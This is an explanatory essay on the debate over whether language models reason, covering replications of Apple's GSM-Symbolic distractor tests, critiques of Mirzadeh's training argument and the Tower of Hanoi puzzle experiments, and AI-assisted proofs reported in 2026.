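Some of their scores differ a lot from the Apple team's, perhaps because the developers had updated the models in the meantime. The new scores also strengthen the suspicion of copying errors. Gemma-7b's score, which halved in the Apple table, barely changed in their results, going from 48.0 to 47.7 percent. The base version of Llama3-8b fell by almost eight points, whereas the Apple table shows it improving by nearly 14.

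The researchers then looked for causes. After they accounted for the size of the numbers, four of the eight drops were no longer significant. They also tried four other prompt formats, two of which asked the model to write a short Python program instead of calculating the answer itself. With the usual prompt, Phi-2 had scored 60.0 percent on the original problems and 39.7 percent on the new versions. With the simpler of the two programming prompts, it scored 63.0 percent on the originals and 66.6 percent on the new versions. Phi-2's drop, the only one that had survived the strictest test, therefore seems to have come mostly from arithmetic errors, since the model could translate the new problems into the right operations about as well as the old ones.

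For two models, the base version of Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b, the researchers found no better explanation than pattern matching. Both did worse on the new questions with the usual prompt, and larger numbers didn't explain the drops. This gives the Apple team some support, but only by elimination. Neither drop was significant after correction for multiple tests, and both shrank and lost significance with every other prompt. A model that had absorbed GSM8K in its usual format might behave this way, but the researchers acknowledge that a model merely sensitive to formatting might too.

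Their study covers only part of the dispute. They tested no closed models, no models larger than 27 billion parameters and none more recent than the original study. They also left out the longer questions and the distractors, which had produced the largest drops.

### New distractors

The Apple team never released GSM-NoOp, so anyone repeating the distractor test has to write new distractors. The forum users who complained in 2026 that people were still sharing the Apple results had used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to do this. They asked it to add an irrelevant remark to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, with the three examples printed in the paper as a guide. This gave them 945 usable questions, which they used to test Opus 4.6 itself, Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the paper came out.

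At first, the drop reappeared at close to its original size. But many of the supposedly irrelevant remarks were relevant. In one problem, the added clause said that a review had changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which affects the number of points. A model that correctly allowed for this would have been marked wrong.

The replicators therefore used another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to sort the distractors into truly irrelevant, ambiguous and actually relevant. It classified only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant. One of the 117 mentioned a discount for buying 50 or more anchors in a problem about a smaller purchase. On those 117 questions, the three models scored between 0 and 2 points lower than they did without a distractor, a difference too small to distinguish from no drop.

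The result for GPT-4o is the most informative. The model lost 32 points in the Apple study but almost nothing in the replication, and later improvements can't explain the difference because the replicators used the same version. The sample is small, at 117 questions. With scores around 95 percent, the margin of error is about four points either way, or somewhat more if several questions share a template. That could hide a modest weakness but not a drop of 32 points.

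The replicators conclude that models were sensibly guessing that the extra information mattered. That is likely true of many of the questions they threw out. It explains the Apple results only if the Apple team's distractors were equally ambiguous, and the argument for that is weaker. The replicators point out that their unfiltered questions produced almost the same drop as the originals. But two sets of questions can produce the same drop for different reasons, one because the extra information changes the answer and the other because models mishandle information that doesn't.

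The choice of auditor is a more serious problem. A model that wrongly treats a remark as relevant will tend to label it relevant or ambiguous, and the filter will then remove it. An audit by a model can therefore remove the questions that mislead models. This audit rejected a remark that some items had been on sale for €12 each the month before, on the grounds that either price might be valid. The remark is very similar to the one in the problem where o1-preview calculated Liam's bill using last year's prices. Few people would call Liam's problem ambiguous, but this audit might well have excluded it.

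The replicators also had Opus 4.6 audit the questions. It would have kept 36 percent of them, compared with GPT-5.5's 12 percent, and the two agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-5.5's strictness. But Opus 4.6 had written the distractors and was one of the models under test, so it is a poor check on whether models share a blind spot. A better check would be to have people judge the remarks without seeing any model's answers, preferably starting with those the Apple team used.

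## Mirzadeh's argument about training and scaling, and later results

The Apple tests show how certain models did on certain questions. Mirzadeh made a broader argument on Machine Learning Street Talk on 19 March 2025, without the co-authors, about what a model trained to predict text can do at all. Apple also posted a talk Mirzadeh gave at a company workshop that year, *Reasoning, Intelligence & Large Language Models*.

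### Intelligence and achievement

According to a published summary of the podcast conversation, Mirzadeh distinguishes achievement (what a system can score on a benchmark) from intelligence (what it understands). The main example is chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, found strategies that nobody had used before. Grandmasters use such programs to develop theory, not to memorize moves. They can also apply a principle such as "control the centre" outside chess, whereas AlphaZero's knowledge is limited to the game. Mirzadeh thinks that current AI cannot abstract in this way because of how it is built.

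Mirzadeh's argument starts from how LLMs are trained. At each word in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word and receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next word. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 0.11 when p is 0.9. The average penalty, called the cross-entropy, is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of the text. Mirzadeh concludes that such a model cannot reason beyond what that distribution of text contains, and that genuine reasoning may need a fundamentally different kind of system.

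Mirzadeh also proposes measuring intelligence by how fast a system learns new things rather than by its current scores. An LLM would do badly on this measure even if it answered every GSM8K question correctly, because it needs vastly more text than a child does to learn the same arithmetic. Learning speed is worth measuring, but a slow learner can still reason well about what it has learned. Mirzadeh could therefore be right about how to measure intelligence even if LLMs do reason.

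### From predicting text to reasoning

The GSM-Symbolic paper never defines formal reasoning, but Mirzadeh and colleagues define "logical reasoning" as the process by which a human or a machine "employs logical steps to achieve a 'novel' goal". They stress novelty to exclude memorized solutions and the mimicking of steps seen before. They also link the definition to breaking a problem into parts and composing the steps that solve it.

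Their experiments mostly test whether a solver treats the same problem in the same way each time, rather than whether it can pursue a novel goal. Counting Oliver's kiwis is not a novel goal. A pocket calculator is perfectly consistent but never pursues one, while a mathematician who often drops a minus sign can still find a new theorem. Consistency is therefore weaker evidence of logical reasoning, as the paper defines it, than the abstract implies.

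The podcast argument does concern novelty, but it has a gap. Cross-entropy measures how well a model predicts text, not how the model does it. Suppose one model has memorized every sum in its training text and another has learned to add. Both can predict those sums equally well, but only the second will get a new sum right. To conclude that an LLM cannot reason, Mirzadeh needs the further premise that training in practice produces something closer to the first model. That may be true of some models, but it has to be shown by experiments, because the loss function doesn't imply it.

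If "beyond the distribution" means doing better than the people who produced the data, the claim is false. In *Transcendence*, a study of models trained to imitate human chess players, two models played better than the players they had learned from. Players make different mistakes, so the move most of them would choose tends to be better than any one player's choice. A third model, trained on games by players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, and the researchers suspect that its data were not varied enough. The result refutes only the crudest version of the claim, because averaging away other people's mistakes is very different from inventing a strategy.

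The evidence supports Mirzadeh's view better if the phrase means combining familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. The blogger Sean Goedecke describes a study in which researchers trained a small model to carry out sequences of simple operations. When they asked for a sequence that wasn't in the training data, the model often produced a similar one that was, even though it could perform each operation separately. Slightly longer sequences and meaningless extra symbols also caused errors. This is the behaviour Mirzadeh describes. But a small model with narrow training data has little to generalize from, so the study shows only that training can end in pattern matching.

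The cross-entropy argument also covers only the first stage of training. Developers now usually add reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many attempts at a problem and training makes the kinds that reach the right answer more likely. A solution that nobody has written down earns the full reward if its answer is correct. AlphaZero learned from wins and losses in a similar way, and Mirzadeh credits it with unprecedented strategies. Mirzadeh's own example therefore shows that a system can go beyond anything in human records when its training rewards success. This leaves only the chess argument's point about transfer, that AlphaZero could not use its discoveries elsewhere.

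One reply is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already produces occasionally. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which models without this training solved as many problems as models with it when given enough attempts. They found much the same on one set of mathematics problems, but on puzzles of medium difficulty the models with this training kept their advantage.

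### The puzzle experiments

Those puzzles come from the second well-known Apple paper on reasoning, to which Mirzadeh and Parshin Shojaee contributed equally. The team wanted problems that were less likely to have leaked into training data and whose size they could control, and they used software to check every move. In one of the four puzzles, Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

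On small puzzles, ordinary LLMs matched or beat "reasoning models", which developers train to write long chains of thought. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds solved almost none of the large ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, these models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure did not help.

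The comparison most relevant to Mirzadeh's argument is between two puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking". Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, but only about four in River Crossing, where three pairs of people can cross in 11 moves. "The Illusion of Thinking" suggests that the model had seen few larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web. That may be right, but a formal reasoner who knew the simple repeating rule for Tower of Hanoi could show the same gap, because River Crossing requires a search.

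Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, raised the main objections to the design. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a boat that holds three, but the Apple team counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism. Lawsen also argued that models shortened long lists of moves to save space. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they were nearly always right in a small number of trials.

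In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, explaining that the puzzle's dynamics change at that size. They don't plainly concede that those puzzles were impossible, but they point out that models already failed with three pairs, which is a fair defense of the remaining data.

Their reply about length is stronger. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. By Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens (word fragments) per move, the whole solution needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a separate Tower of Hanoi test in which no model ran out of space, and also concludes that length limits were not the main problem. Random slips don't explain the collapse either. A model that slipped about once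 every 40 moves would finish the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so something about the larger puzzles made each move less reliable.

Lawsen's programming test is weak evidence, because the program for Tower of Hanoi is a textbook example that models have probably seen. But they have probably seen the rule for solving the puzzle too, so the Apple team was mostly testing whether models could follow a known procedure for a long time without a mistake. Failing to do so is a real weakness, but it is again a weakness in consistency.

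It may also be out of date. In July 2026, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the earlier Apple results "wrong" in an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". Apple did not make its researchers available for interviews. If Bubeck is right about newer models, the 2025 measurements can still be accurate, but the paper's suggestion that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning" looks much weaker.

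### Proofs that were in no training data

On 2 December 2025, Mirzadeh and Farajtabar gave a talk, *Beyond Benchmarks*, at the NeurIPS conference. In the abstract, they say true reasoning involves solving novel problems, breaking them into steps, generalizing to new contexts, recombining partial results and generating new hypotheses. They call these "capabilities current systems largely lack".

AI systems did much of this in the following year. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in geometry, in "one shot", according to Quanta Magazine. In September, another OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, about the equations for fluid motion, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released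 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the 1970s.

The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent programs had checked the proof. Others confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Lean's mathematical library. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The VP ≠ VNP proofs also have Lean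 versions.

These proofs meet the definition in the GSM-Symbolic paper. Nobody had proved either theorem before, so the goal was novel, and the steps were logical because Lean would have rejected them otherwise. Contamination could explain a high score on GSM8K, but it can't explain these proofs because no training text could have contained them.

A defender of Mirzadeh's view could say that the models copied each step from existing mathematics. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports a number theorist's remark that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, gave Quanta Magazine a similar account of reasoning models in general. He said they perform "approximate retrieval", which is between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching,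 and combine the pieces into a plausible result that something else can verify. But human mathematicians also build on known steps, and retrieval could supply only the pieces of these proofs. Someone or something had to choose the pieces and put them in an order that worked, and Mirzadeh and colleagues count composing steps as part of reasoning.

Torres reports that Alpöge spent months on repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in a simpler setting, then moved it to one that might allow two ideas to combine, and says Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together. There was less room for human help in the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. Torres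 notes that most of them came from a single prompt.

Software helped as well. Shojaee and colleagues argue that access to tools raises a model's scores without improving its reasoning, and they compare the model to a student who uses software in an integration exam. The comparison works for exams, where the software already has a way to get the answer, but no such software exists for an open problem. They acknowledge that tools become valuable when nobody knows a suitable algorithm and developing one takes "compositional reasoning". Lean, for example, can catch a faulty step in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but a person or a model still has to find the proof.

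Mirzadeh and Farajtabar's abstract contains a more basic objection, that reasoning is about "how" models solve problems and not just what they answer. There are good reasons not to trust a model's own account of how it got an answer. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant text, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not drop. In another study, between 30 and 60 percent of the "thinking steps" had little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. When the answer is a proof, though, it consists of the logical steps themselves. Anyone with enough computing power can check those steps in the code, even though we may never learn what went on inside Claude.

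### What this means for scaling

Farajtabar predicted in his thread that more data, bigger models and more computing power would not fundamentally solve the problem. If he meant that developers could not make LLMs reason by continuing to expand the models and their training, the prediction has failed, at least by the paper's definition of reasoning.

A narrower version of the claim, that larger models trained on more text by the same methods would not become reasoners, is still open. Between 2024 and 2026, developers scaled up their models, but they also relied more on reinforcement learning, let models work for much longer before answering, and connected them to programs that run code or check proofs. Neither the 2026 results nor the Apple team's fine-tuning test on one small model can show which of these changes mattered most.

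One comparison in *The Illusion of Thinking* slightly favours the narrower version. The team compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same underlying models, such as DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and gave both the same amount of computation for their answers. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles. Size can't account for that difference, so the extra training probably does. But the result doesn't rule out that size also helps, and larger models may well benefit more from the extra training.

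The claim from the podcast that reasoning may need a fundamentally different kind of system has held up less well. Kambhampati, who is sceptical that these models reason, agrees that reasoning models are LLMs with more specific training and that "there is no extra magic". The companies keep many details secret, so this account may be incomplete. But as far as outsiders can tell, the systems that produced the new mathematics were developed directly from the kind that Mirzadeh thought inadequate.

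### Uneven performance

A model that can help prove a new theorem may still be unreliable on simpler tasks. Quanta Magazine describes research by Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute in which reasoning models did very well on analogy-like visual puzzles by relying on superficial shortcuts. A solver that depends on shortcuts will make mistakes when those shortcuts stop working, as Mirzadeh's account of pattern matching predicts.

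Random errors can also make a model's answers inconsistent, even without pattern matching. Suppose a model answers 97 percent of easy questions correctly and slips at random on the rest. It will get all five versions of a question right only about 86 percent of the time. Even if changes in wording never confused it, the model would fail the standard in the Apple team's 2025 reply, which says that a true reasoner solves every renamed version of a problem it can solve once. On arithmetic problems like Apple's, the 2026 replication with new distractors found almost no drop in accuracy after excluding unclear questions.

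The remaining errors matter more when nothing catches them. Lean checks proofs, so a model can fail many times to prove a theorem without doing any harm. Someone who asks a chatbot to work out a bill usually has no such check. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose group published results similar to Apple's puzzle findings, told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".
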